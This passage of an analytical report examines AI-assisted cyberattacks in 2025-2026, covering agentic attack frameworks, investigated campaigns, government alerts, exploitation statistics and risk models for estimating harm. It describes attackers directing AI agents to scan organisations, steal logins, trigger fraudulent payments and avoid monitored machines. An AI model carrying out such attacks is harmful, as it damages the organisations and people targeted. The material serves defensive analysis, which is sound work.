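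The most automated operation used CyberStrikeAI, another freely available framework, with 44 agents, each with its own task. In a short period in October, they checked at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. The system produced a report on each organisation in the same format, with an index of evidence. TrendAI calls this "validation activity", so these are not confirmed break-ins.

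On another server, a person led the attack and used a language model to help plan it and write tools. The campaign lasted 24 days in August and September. The attacker got into a mapping server that still had its original password and stole land records, login details and emails. The owner of the remaining server used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI considered this person experienced, with at least six campaigns between January and October.

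The clearest theft therefore occurred in a case where a person did much of the work. Three cases are too few to show that people are better at theft than AI. But the number of agents used in an operation is a poor guide to how much damage it did, and "AI was involved" can mean anything from a better script to a system that handles nearly the whole attack.

### From access to money in India

Herley argued that getting into an account is often easier than getting money out of it. Attacks on Indian banks and financial technology companies suggest that AI agents can also help attackers get the money out. The attackers altered business records or approvals so that the company's own payment process sent the money, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

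CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, said AI agents had cut the time between first access and final impact in one such campaign from days to a few hours. India's cybercrime centre said attacks of this kind had led to unauthorised payments of tens of millions of rupees. CERT-In did not say how much companies had improperly paid out in the incidents it described.

These are the main figures for the cases in which investigators described a single campaign:

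| Case | Investigator | Targets | Known break-ins | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Anthropic | At least 17 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Espionage, 2025 | Anthropic | About 30 | A small number | Unclear |
| Credential theft, 2026 | Google | Unclear | Unclear (thousands of login details) | Under 6 hours to build and launch |
| Storm-0940, 2026 | Microsoft | More than 2,250 tenants | Many | Under 3 hours to privileged access in several attacks |
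| Vapor Panda, 2026 | CrowdStrike | More than 200 | 9 | 11 days for the campaign |
| CyberStrikeAI, 2026 | TrendAI | At least 19 | Unclear | A short period in October |

The times cover different parts of an attack, so they can't be ranked. Only Vapor Panda's figures are complete enough to calculate a success rate, and even those depend on what CrowdStrike could see.

### What the FBI, CISA and the NCSC concluded

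By early December 2026, government agencies had reached a fairly consistent view, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) stated most plainly in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). CISA says attackers using these frameworks work faster, go after more organisations and try a greater variety of routes into each one, but their techniques and the flaws they target don't change.

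The NCSC reached a similar conclusion in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin reports that it found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers were exploiting and said good basic security could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It said the agents searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run because of cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers of AI access. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks took systems down, while others gave the attackers a foothold for further work by agents or people.

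Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). Their agreement makes the conclusions more credible, but less so than if they were fully independent, because the agencies share information and read the same company reports.

The FBI returned to the subject on December 5 in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (A US executive order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence.") The FBI describes "largely automated" campaigns since at least October against targets including government and law enforcement. It named no culprits and announced no arrests, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

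In the "largely automated" campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Anthropic described the same human role a year earlier, although people now seem to oversee far more targets at once.

The FBI went further than the other agencies in its November alert, which said that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run sophisticated attacks. RAND's retest with Claude Code makes this plausible, but the investigated cases offer little direct support. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda had years of experience, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers in South Korea. Novices may well be using ARTEX, but the best-documented cases mostly show experienced groups doing more of what they already did.

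### Whether speed and breadth are a new capability

The NCSC said that the tools its investigators saw agents using "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already has, but it said in the same post that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if the tools are old and the improvement comes from how quickly and thoroughly the agents use them.

The NCSC's reassurance is useful to a defender deciding what to fix. Veldhoek's problem is still the forgotten login server, and the company can still solve it by updating or disconnecting the server, without first needing a special defence against AI.

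However, an attacker's thoroughness can greatly change a defender's estimate of the chance of a break-in. Suppose Veldhoek has 100 places where somebody might have left a password or an outdated program, and each has a 2% chance of letting an intruder in. A person with time to check five of them has about a 10% chance of getting in. An agent that uses the same techniques to check all 100 has about an 87% chance, if the places are independent.

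Speed can have a similar effect. If the water utility's security team needs four hours to confirm an alarm and disconnect a machine, it can stop an intruder who takes two days to reach the important systems but not one who takes three hours, even if both set off the same alarm.

Speed and breadth therefore count as capabilities from a victim's point of view, because they let attackers succeed where they would previously have failed. But if the utility has closed every weakness that the agents know how to exploit, 100 attempts will do no better than five. Scanners such as ZMap already gave attackers enormous breadth years ago. Agents can also react to what they find, which makes many more of the machines on a scanner's list worth investigating further.

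The NCSC's statement also describes what attackers were doing in the autumn of 2026, often with cheap models. KBY Technologies reports that a week later, after AISI's results with stronger models, the NCSC wrote of "a significant step up in cyber capability". Attackers using models that strong might find flaws that no checklist covers.

### Noisy attackers and missing malware

Agents that try everything generate a lot of activity. The FBI and the NCSC both say the frameworks' activity is conspicuous, which should help defenders. But the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, and Vapor Panda's agents were already avoiding monitored computers.

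Noise is also useful only to defenders who can act on it in time. The FBI therefore recommends that systems automatically cancel stolen login details and isolate affected machines, and that people review those decisions afterwards. At Veldhoek, a false alarm might lock the bookkeeper out on payday, which would be acceptable once a year but not every week.

The FBI published about 100 network addresses linked to the attacks, along with traces typical of ARTEX. It cautioned that an address may now belong to a harmless user and that attackers can change some of the other traces. Paine and colleagues placed network addresses near the bottom of their pyramid for the same reason.

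The FBI also says that attackers are bypassing traditional malware and taking over accounts that programs use to communicate with one another. Even a skilled analyst with AI tools then has no suspicious file to reverse engineer. The evidence is in sign-in records that may look like normal business, so looking like a legitimate user matters more in such an attack than disguising code.

### Why public cases favour attacks that somebody caught

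Investigators could describe Vapor Panda, Recon and the three operations in Japan because attackers had left servers exposed. Anthropic detected its cases because the attackers used Anthropic's model. A group that runs an open-weight model on a well-hidden server avoids both kinds of detection, so its attacks are less likely to appear in a report about AI.

Suppose there are 50 careless and 50 careful AI-assisted campaigns, and investigators identify AI use in 40% of the careless ones but only 4% of the careful ones. They would then publish 20 careless cases and two careful ones. Someone who read all 22 reports would think that about nine in ten AI-assisted attackers are careless, although the true share is half. This selection may partly explain the belief that AI attacks are noisy.

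Well-known tools are also easier to recognise. Once defenders knew what ARTEX looked like, they could connect new attacks to it, but they might mistake an attack that used a private framework for the work of a fast human team. ARTEX's share of known cases may therefore be much larger than its share of all AI-assisted attacks.

Reports can also exaggerate, because security companies have little reason to publish detailed accounts of agents that failed, and most failed attempts go unreported. Microsoft's figures are less affected by this bias because Microsoft runs the cloud service that Storm-0940 attacked and can see failed sign-ins as well as successful ones. Nobody at Veldhoek would keep such records. If an agent used a stolen password to get in through the forgotten login server and took the pump designs, the company's security firm might record it as an ordinary theft by a person.

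## Counts of AI-assisted attacks and what they can prove

Counts of AI-assisted attacks leave out those that investigators mistake for unaided human work. They can also be too high, because some treat every attack by a suspected AI user as AI-assisted. Figures that don't depend on recognising AI, such as how soon attackers exploit a new flaw, can therefore also help show whether AI has made attacks more common.

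### The AI Hacking Incidents database

The online database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used or may have used AI. On November 17, 2026, it had 289 entries: five from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200 entries, two and a half times the total for 2025.

Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, built and runs the database. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he says he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI, and that he has definitely missed some cases and got others wrong.

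Each entry has one of three grades. An attack is "confirmed" (146 entries) if the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says attackers used AI and has evidence such as logs. It is "strong" (110) if a credible security firm infers AI use from traces such as comments in the code. The other 33 are "suspected", for example because the only evidence is the attacker's own claim.

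The grade covers only whether AI was used, so a confirmed attack may have failed. One confirmed entry, for example, is a 2024 attempt to deceive the password company LastPass by imitating its chief executive's voice. An AI company can also confirm an attack using logs that nobody else can see. Only 57 of the 289 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers.

The entries also differ greatly in size. A romance scam that used AI-made pictures of Brad Pitt is one entry, and Storm-0940's sign-in attempts against more than 2,250 tenants would also be one entry.

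The yearly totals depend heavily on when companies decide to publish. All five entries for February 2024 are state groups that used ChatGPT, which OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed together. Three of the entries for October 2024 come from one OpenAI report, so two announcements account for eight of the 27 attacks recorded that year. If attackers had used AI in 1,000 operations every year, and the share that somebody wrote up had grown from 2.7% to 8% to 17.7%, the database would show the same yearly totals. Its front page carries a similar warning. MIT's tracker of AI incidents has a similar weakness, because it relies on reports that people submit to another database.

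The share of attacks in which AI did some of the work itself, rather than only assisting a person, is more informative than the totals. It rose from none of 27 in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45%) in 2026. More attention to AI attacks in general would raise the totals without changing this share. Security companies prefer to write about the most autonomous attacks, so 45% is probably too high for AI-assisted attacks as a whole. But a rise from zero to almost half is hard to explain by that preference alone, and it fits the investigated cases.

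### CrowdStrike's 89%

CrowdStrike found that AI-assisted attacks rose by 89% in 2025, according to ASIS's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* (2026). ASIS, an association of security professionals, doesn't give the rule for deciding which attacks to include or the starting number, so the rise could be from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900.

The counting rule matters even more than the starting number. CrowdStrike could have counted attacks in which its analysts saw signs of AI, a total that rises whenever analysts get better at spotting AI. Or it could have counted all attacks by groups known to use AI, in which case a group that carries out 50 attacks a year and uses a chatbot in one of them adds 50 to the total.

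CrowdStrike also measures "breakout time", which is how long intruders take to get from the first machine to others. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to identify whether the intruders used AI. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, which CrowdStrike calls 65% faster than in 2024. That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024, and the 70% reduction since 2021 implies about 97 minutes in 2021. Breakout time therefore fell by roughly 21% a year between 2021 and 2024, and by 40% in 2025.

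The fall began before most attackers had access to a language model, so AI can't be the only cause. Attackers have also turned to stolen logins, which leave them less to set up. In 2025, 82% of the attacks CrowdStrike detected involved no malware. AI could still explain why the fall sped up that year, though one year's change is weak evidence.

### A working paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware attacks

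*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" threat actors. Two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a cyber risk company, wrote the paper.

The 2,272 attacks are all the attacks listed for eight groups that Siegel and colleagues label as AI users, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. They did not examine whether AI played a part in each attack. For several groups, they cite a general US government page about the group. For Akira, they cite an online prediction that the group would start AI-driven attacks in 2025, yet they count 314 attacks that Akira carried out in 2024.

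The total of 2,811 is just as odd. In a later table in the paper, the 2024 attacks by the "top 10 AI associated" ransomware groups add up to exactly 2,811, so the total seems to leave out every other ransomware group. The 80.83% is the share of attacks by ten supposed AI users that came from eight of them, so it can't support conclusions about ransomware in general.

Reporters repeated the figure anyway. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and called the data real-world and comprehensive. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then publicly criticized the MIT Sloan paper, noting that it described even Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and said it was updating it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware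 was growing and that someone should find a way to measure it.

Beaumont was right about the method, but he went further than his evidence. Quoted in *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he argues that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", because the companies that respond to attacks still see stolen passwords and unpatched devices as the ways in. But when those companies find that someone used a stolen password, they often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the script that tried it. Anthropic had also reported its extortion case a few months earlier. The real share in 2024 is still unknown.

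### Why an ARTEX console is not an attacker

Researchers at the security company Intezer counted something more concrete, the web pages, called consoles, that people use to control ARTEX. Many users leave their console open to the internet, where scanners can find it.

The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the scan found 8,427 consoles between June 1 and November 24. In August, fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week. After the developer withdrew the code on October 8, between 900 and 1,300 appeared each week, totaling 7,596.

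The number of attackers may have grown much less than the number of consoles. The scan counted network addresses, and half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. An attacker who moved to a new address every eight days would be counted as about six consoles between the withdrawal and the end of the scan. About 4,200 consoles were online in the final week, which is a better estimate of how many were in use at once.

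Many of those belonged to researchers and professional testers. News of the attacks must have made plenty of them curious, so publicity could explain much of the growth. Only 14 of the 154 freely available frameworks in Miessler's separate index have turned up in real attacks, which also suggests that availability is a poor measure of misuse.

The scan also misses careful attackers, who hide their consoles, and a single console can direct agents against hundreds of organisations, as Vapor Panda's did. Even if only one in 20 of the 4,200 consoles the scan found belonged to attackers, that would be 210 consoles.

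### How soon attackers exploit a new flaw

If AI helps attackers turn published flaws into exploits, the time between publication and first use should shrink. Several organisations measure this time, and they report figures of three, five, 80 and 272 days for roughly the same real-world conditions.

Studies' estimates of the delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation differ mostly because they include different flaws. Suppose attackers start exploiting three flaws this month, which were published two days, 80 days and four years earlier. The median delay is 80 days. A study that included only flaws published this month would find a median of two days, and it could never find a long delay.

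The security company Rapid7 reported an average of three days for serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). In 2025, the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws was five days, down from 8.5 (Rapid7, 2026). *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) used the whole list and got 272 days. That figure is probably too high, because the list only began in late 2021 and many flaws were added years after attackers first used them.

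The trend is easier to judge from data by VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws and used the same method for 2025 and the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median delay fell from 120 days to 80, but the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. That share was 23.6% in 2024, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so 2025 may have been the unusual year.

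Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days also stayed steady, at roughly 200 per half-year. The speed-up therefore came from flaws that had been public for more than a month. Most of these presumably had fixes, like the flaws APT45 was studying with thousands of requests to Gemini. This fits the idea that AI helps attackers work through the backlog of known flaws, but VulnCheck's data can't show which attackers used AI.

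### How many flaws attackers exploit

VulnCheck and Google agree that attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, but not on how many more:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, VulnCheck (January–June 2026) | 74 | 83 | +12% |
| All, Google (January–August 2026) | 11 | 18 | +67% |
| Zero-days, Google (January–August 2026) | 8 | 11 | +38% |

Google's figures come from *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). VulnCheck's list is several times as long as Google's, so a few dozen extra cases change its total by a smaller percentage. Google's data suggest that flaws with published fixes account for slightly more than half of the increase. Google's researchers call it only "possible" that attackers are using AI to exploit these flaws more quickly.

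Software makers and researchers are also publishing more flaws each month, up from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, partly because they use AI to look for them. AI could therefore lead to more attacks even if no attackers use it. For example, an AI agent run by researchers found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were within a week.

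VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws.

The number of published exploits is a worse measure than the number of exploited flaws. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, close to the total for all of 2025. Staff usually rejected an entry because it contained no exploit, and AI-written articles and placeholders were common.

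Break-ins can also become more common because defenders get slower, even if attackers change nothing. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time to install a fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). If attackers start using a flaw on day 30, a company that installs the fix on day 32 is exposed for two days, and one that installs it on day 43 is exposed for 13. The growing number of flaws to fix is a likely reason for the delay, so AI may have contributed to it too.

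### The surge in October 2026

The clearest sign of a rise in actual break-ins comes from the companies that victims call for help. Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and most reported large increases, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Compared with October 2025, incidents rose 72% at Kroll, 60% at LevelBlue and 27% at Booz Allen Hamilton. Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June.

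Not every firm saw this. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7's incidents rose by 41%, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Huntress mainly serves small and medium-sized companies like Veldhoek, so attackers may have concentrated on larger businesses.

Some firms counted requests for help, which can rise faster than break-ins. If 100 victims each call one firm in September, and another 100 each call three firms in October because the first two are full, requests triple while the number of victims stays the same. Frightening news also makes companies report incidents they would previously have ignored. But several firms counted the incidents they handled, and that number rose too, so the surge was probably real.

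The increase doesn't appear in every kind of data. Check Point counted 2,550 attempted attacks per organisation per week in October, 32% more than a year earlier but 9% fewer than in September, according to *Risky GenAI use and ransomware see a rise in cyberattacks* (Gibson, 2026). Attackers may have succeeded more often with fewer attempts, as one would expect from AI agents that react to what they find. Or the two sets of figures may cover different attacks, since organisations don't call an incident response firm about most of the attempts that Check Point blocks.

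AI agents are the most plausible main cause, because the surge came in the same weeks as the spread of ARTEX and the campaigns that CrowdStrike and Microsoft documented. But one month's coincidence is weak evidence. Christiaan Beek, Rapid7's intelligence lead, said in late October that the feared explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized", and that only 8% of the threat reports his team tracked from July to September involved operational use of AI.

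Incident responders could test whether AI explains the rise in attacks. If 8% of attacks in September also involved AI, a firm with 100 cases that month would have had eight such attacks. If its cases then rose to 150 in October entirely because of AI, 58 of them, or 39%, would involve AI. Responders won't recognise every case, but if they find signs of AI in only 10% of October's cases, something else must have caused much of the rise.

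Popular lists of attacks in October 2026 are little help in counting those that used AI. Mark (2026), in *Black October is causing billions in damages per PER DAY*, reposted a list of 129 "incidents" in ten days. The list included flaws that Anthropic had found in its own laboratory and airline records that researchers had discovered in June. Hackmageddon's *October 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026) counts publicly reported incidents more consistently and lists 438 for the month, but it could not determine the motive for nearly half of them, let alone whether AI was involved.

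### Ransomware victims and financial losses

Ransomware gangs pressure victims by naming them on "leak sites". Rapid7 counted 1,112 US listings in the third quarter of 2026, according to Pogorelec. Victims who pay quickly may never be listed, and criminals sometimes invent victims, so changes in these listings partly reflect changes in how gangs operate. In the ten countries with the most reports, listed attacks on governments rose from 48 to 55 between the second and third quarters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

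Gangs may also have reached a capacity limit that AI has not removed. One of the victims that called Sygnia on October 29 later agreed to pay a ransom, and the criminals replied that they were too busy and would come back when they had capacity.

Insurance claims and complaints to the police reflect actual losses more closely, but they arrive late. The FBI normally publishes its yearly total of internet crime complaints the following spring, so the effect of October 2026 won't show up until 2027. A few huge thefts can also dominate the totals, so losses could rise sharply in a year when the number of attacks fell. Hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, around four times the previous record of $1.46 billion, set the year before.

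### The PHP flaws

On October 21, PHP's makers fixed two flaws that researchers had found using AI. Attackers with AI seemed likely to exploit the flaws on a mass scale before most sites had installed the fixes, and European governments took websites offline as a precaution. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

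This outcome is limited evidence that the AI threat is exaggerated, partly because five days is a short time. In VulnCheck's data, most of the flaws that attackers eventually exploit are still unexploited a month after publication, though prominent ones tend to be exploited sooner. Website owners' strong reaction may also have prevented the attacks. An intruder who used one of the flaws to get in quietly might go unnoticed for weeks.

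Many sites will have stayed vulnerable for much longer than five days. The credit rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). If PHP users were no quicker, half of the affected systems would still be open to attack in mid-January 2027.

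## Risk models and expert judgement on the scale of attacks

A company deciding whether to release a new language model, or a government deciding how much to spend on defence, has to estimate future harm, which counts of past attacks don't measure. Analysts can build a risk model, which splits the harm into parts that experts estimate separately, or ask experts for a forecast directly.

### From a test score to a yearly loss

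In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a risk model that multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage per successful attack. They built a separate version for each of nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others include data theft with bought passwords and ransomware against small and large companies.

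To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and assumed that the attacker must complete all of them. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances for each step. If an attack on Veldhoek Pumps has five steps that each work 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 5.9% of the time. If AI raises the weakest step to 50%, the attack succeeds five times as often. Making one of the easy steps certain instead adds less than one percentage point to the original 5.9%.

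Murray and colleagues made estimates for three levels of AI. At the baseline, AI gives attackers no useful help. The "current" level is that of the best models in October 2025, which could solve 55% of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench and 12.5% of the tasks in BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. At the "saturated" level, AI can solve even the hardest tasks in both tests.

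Estimating a number of criminals from a Cybench score requires judgement because no formula converts one into the other. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their disagreements and then revised their answers. Each expert made 50 estimates per round. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

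The researchers also had Claude estimate the ransomware scenario, to compare its estimates with people's. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Agreement among the five simulated experts is weak evidence, since they were all the same language model.

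### More attempts, even if fewer of them work

Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as the growth in the total number of attempts:

$$\text{Volume uplift} = \frac{\text{attempts per attacker with AI} \times \text{attackers with AI}}{\text{attempts per attacker without AI} \times \text{attackers without AI}}$$

In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each make ten attacks a year, or 1,000 attempts in total. AI attracts 50 more groups, and all 150 now make 30 attempts each, which raises the total to 4,500, a volume uplift of 4.5. If the new groups are less skilled and the overall success rate falls from 5% to 4%, the number of successful attacks still rises from 50 to 180, or 3.6 times.

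The risk model gave the largest increases in attack volume for amateur phishing and for data theft with bought passwords, at both the current and the saturated level. Data theft at the current level resembles the invented example, because AI increased the number of attempts but not the chance that each would succeed. AI improved that chance in seven of the nine scenarios.

Because the factors multiply, the factor with the largest proportional change has the largest effect. In the example, attempts per group tripled, the number of groups rose by half and the success rate fell by a fifth. Murray and colleagues compare these changes by taking their logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. By this measure, attempts per group account for 64% of all the change in the example, the number of groups for 23%, and the success rate for the remaining 13%, in the opposite direction.

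The example leaves out the damage each successful attack does, and including it could reverse the result. If the average is $200,000, total damage rises from $10 million to $36 million. But if AI mainly makes it worthwhile to attack small companies with less to lose, the average might fall to $50,000. The 180 successes would then do $9 million in damage, slightly less than the original 50 did.

In the risk model, no single factor mattered most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker did not matter most in any. Claude reasoned that more attempts attract more police attention and require more infrastructure. That reasoning looks doubtful after Vapor Panda's campaign against more than 200 organisations, though an espionage group probably worries less about arrest than a criminal gang does.

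The phishing result has a different weakness, which is that neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether AI can deceive people. Their scores are therefore least informative about phishing, the scenario in which total harm rose most at the current level. Experiments with people would be a better input. In the German experiment, for example, tailoring by AI multiplied the click rate by about 1.8.

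### Why the estimate for espionage fell

The risk model estimates that the most capable state spies would carry out fewer attacks with current AI than without it. Part of this decrease comes from Claude's reasoning that AI tools would hinder expert teams and sometimes mislead them. The rest is probably an artifact of how the calculation handles uncertainty.

For quantities such as attempts per year, the risk model uses a distribution whose average is (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6. Suppose the baseline for one group is most likely ten operations a year but could be anywhere from five to 100, which gives an average of about 24. Claude then estimates that with AI the group will most likely carry out 12 operations, with a range of eight to 16, which gives an average of 12. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the average has halved because the new range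 excludes very busy years.

Claude's ranges were often much narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which Murray and colleagues give as one cause of the fall. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI makes state espionage rarer.

### What has changed since October 2025

The "current" level is now badly out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, is probably much closer to "saturated". The risk model also has no level above "saturated", so a language model that barely solves the hardest task gets the same estimate as one that solves it easily.

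Some of the reasoning behind the estimates is also dated. Claude's reasoning about sabotage of large infrastructure sites consistently relied on the assumption that the AI of the time could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits. A year later, two OpenAI models were doing original security research in a simulated network. The idea that AI mostly hinders state hackers is also hard to reconcile with the campaigns that Microsoft and CrowdStrike investigated.

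Other assumptions make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI and that defenders don't respond with new defences. In practice, companies' safeguards block many requests, and comparable open-weight models arrive months later. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their division of harm into four factors is still useful, because someone who disagrees with the total can say which factor's estimate they think is wrong.

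### Deciding how much risk is too much

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a language model needs stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), compared these thresholds and found that many depend only on what a model can do in tests. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, cyber risk is "Critical" if a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Meta starts from outcomes, such as an automated break-in at a company that has installed every security fix and uses two-factor authentication. The AI company Magic sets a numerical threshold, which a model meets if it makes finding zero-days at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker.

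The Zero Energy results come close to meeting OpenAI's definition, at least on one simulated network that nobody was monitoring. But meeting a capability threshold doesn't show how much harm will follow. A model may add little harm if attackers never get access to it or already have something as good.

Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley propose using Bayesian networks, which link uncertain statements so that new evidence about one changes the probability of the others. They see this as a way to combine very different kinds of evidence and keep updating the result, and they use AI-assisted phishing as their case study. Murray and colleagues' risk model is also a Bayesian network.

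In an invented example of a single link, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model greatly increases losses from phishing. Then an experiment finds a high click rate. The analyst would expect this result 80% of the time if the model does greatly increase losses and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so the probability rises to 63%. Six months later, banks report no increase in losses. If that outcome is twice as likely when the model doesn't greatly increase losses, the probability falls to 46%. A company could decide in advance to restrict the model if the probability exceeds 50%.

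This makes disagreements easier to find, but the 80% and 20% figures are still judgements. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a single threshold, and evidence can't settle how much harm is acceptable.

### The NCSC's forecasts

Expert forecasts can draw on secret intelligence that public risk models don't include. In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In 2025, it extended the forecast to 2027 and said the increase was "highly likely" to come from better versions of existing methods rather than new ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%.

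The forecast's claim about existing methods has held up well so far, since the NCSC reported in November 2026 that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. Its claim about volume is harder to judge because it would be right whether attacks rose by 5% or fivefold.

The NCSC's latest prediction is more specific. The agency thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. One such attack would fulfil the prediction, so it could easily come true even if attackers rarely use such malware. If critical infrastructure suffers 20 ransomware attacks by then and each independently has a 10% chance of involving such malware, the chance of at least one case is 88%.

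Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, went further and warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. At the time, officials had seen a surge in the number of flaws software makers were fixing but no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. This is consistent with Horne's warning but doesn't confirm it, since some of those attackers might have struck without AI.

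### Why attackers may gain first

In September 2026, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI agents more freely than defenders can. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political.

An attacker's agent gets clear feedback because an exploit either works or it doesn't, while defenders often can't tell whether an action helped. Defenders also work on live systems, so a bad fix can cut off remote access or stop the business, which is what they were trying to prevent. Martin reports that Chismon concludes a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

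An attacker's agent that fails 99 times in 100 may still be a success. But if Veldhoek's defensive agent made 1,000 changes a year and 1% of them stopped production, the company would have ten shutdowns a year and would switch the agent off. Chismon suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, importance, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting the bookkeeper's laptop for an hour would pass this test easily, but letting an agent rewrite the settings of the machines that build the pumps probably wouldn't.

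This argument is strongest for responding to an attack in progress. It applies much less to finding weaknesses beforehand, because defenders can run an agent against a copy of their systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI did this over two weeks with a copy of its research platform. Several models found serious flaws, and one chained five steps to reach other users' data. AISI's engineers say a routine review would probably have missed this route. Finding it cost less than £150, and AI use for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

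The cost of staff was the larger problem. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it produced the most warnings. Many of these were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort them, while Veldhoek has no such engineers. In the same exercise, a basic commercial alarm system detected none of the autonomous agent's activity, and a more advanced one detected some of it.

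The NCSC warns in its guidance that finding flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

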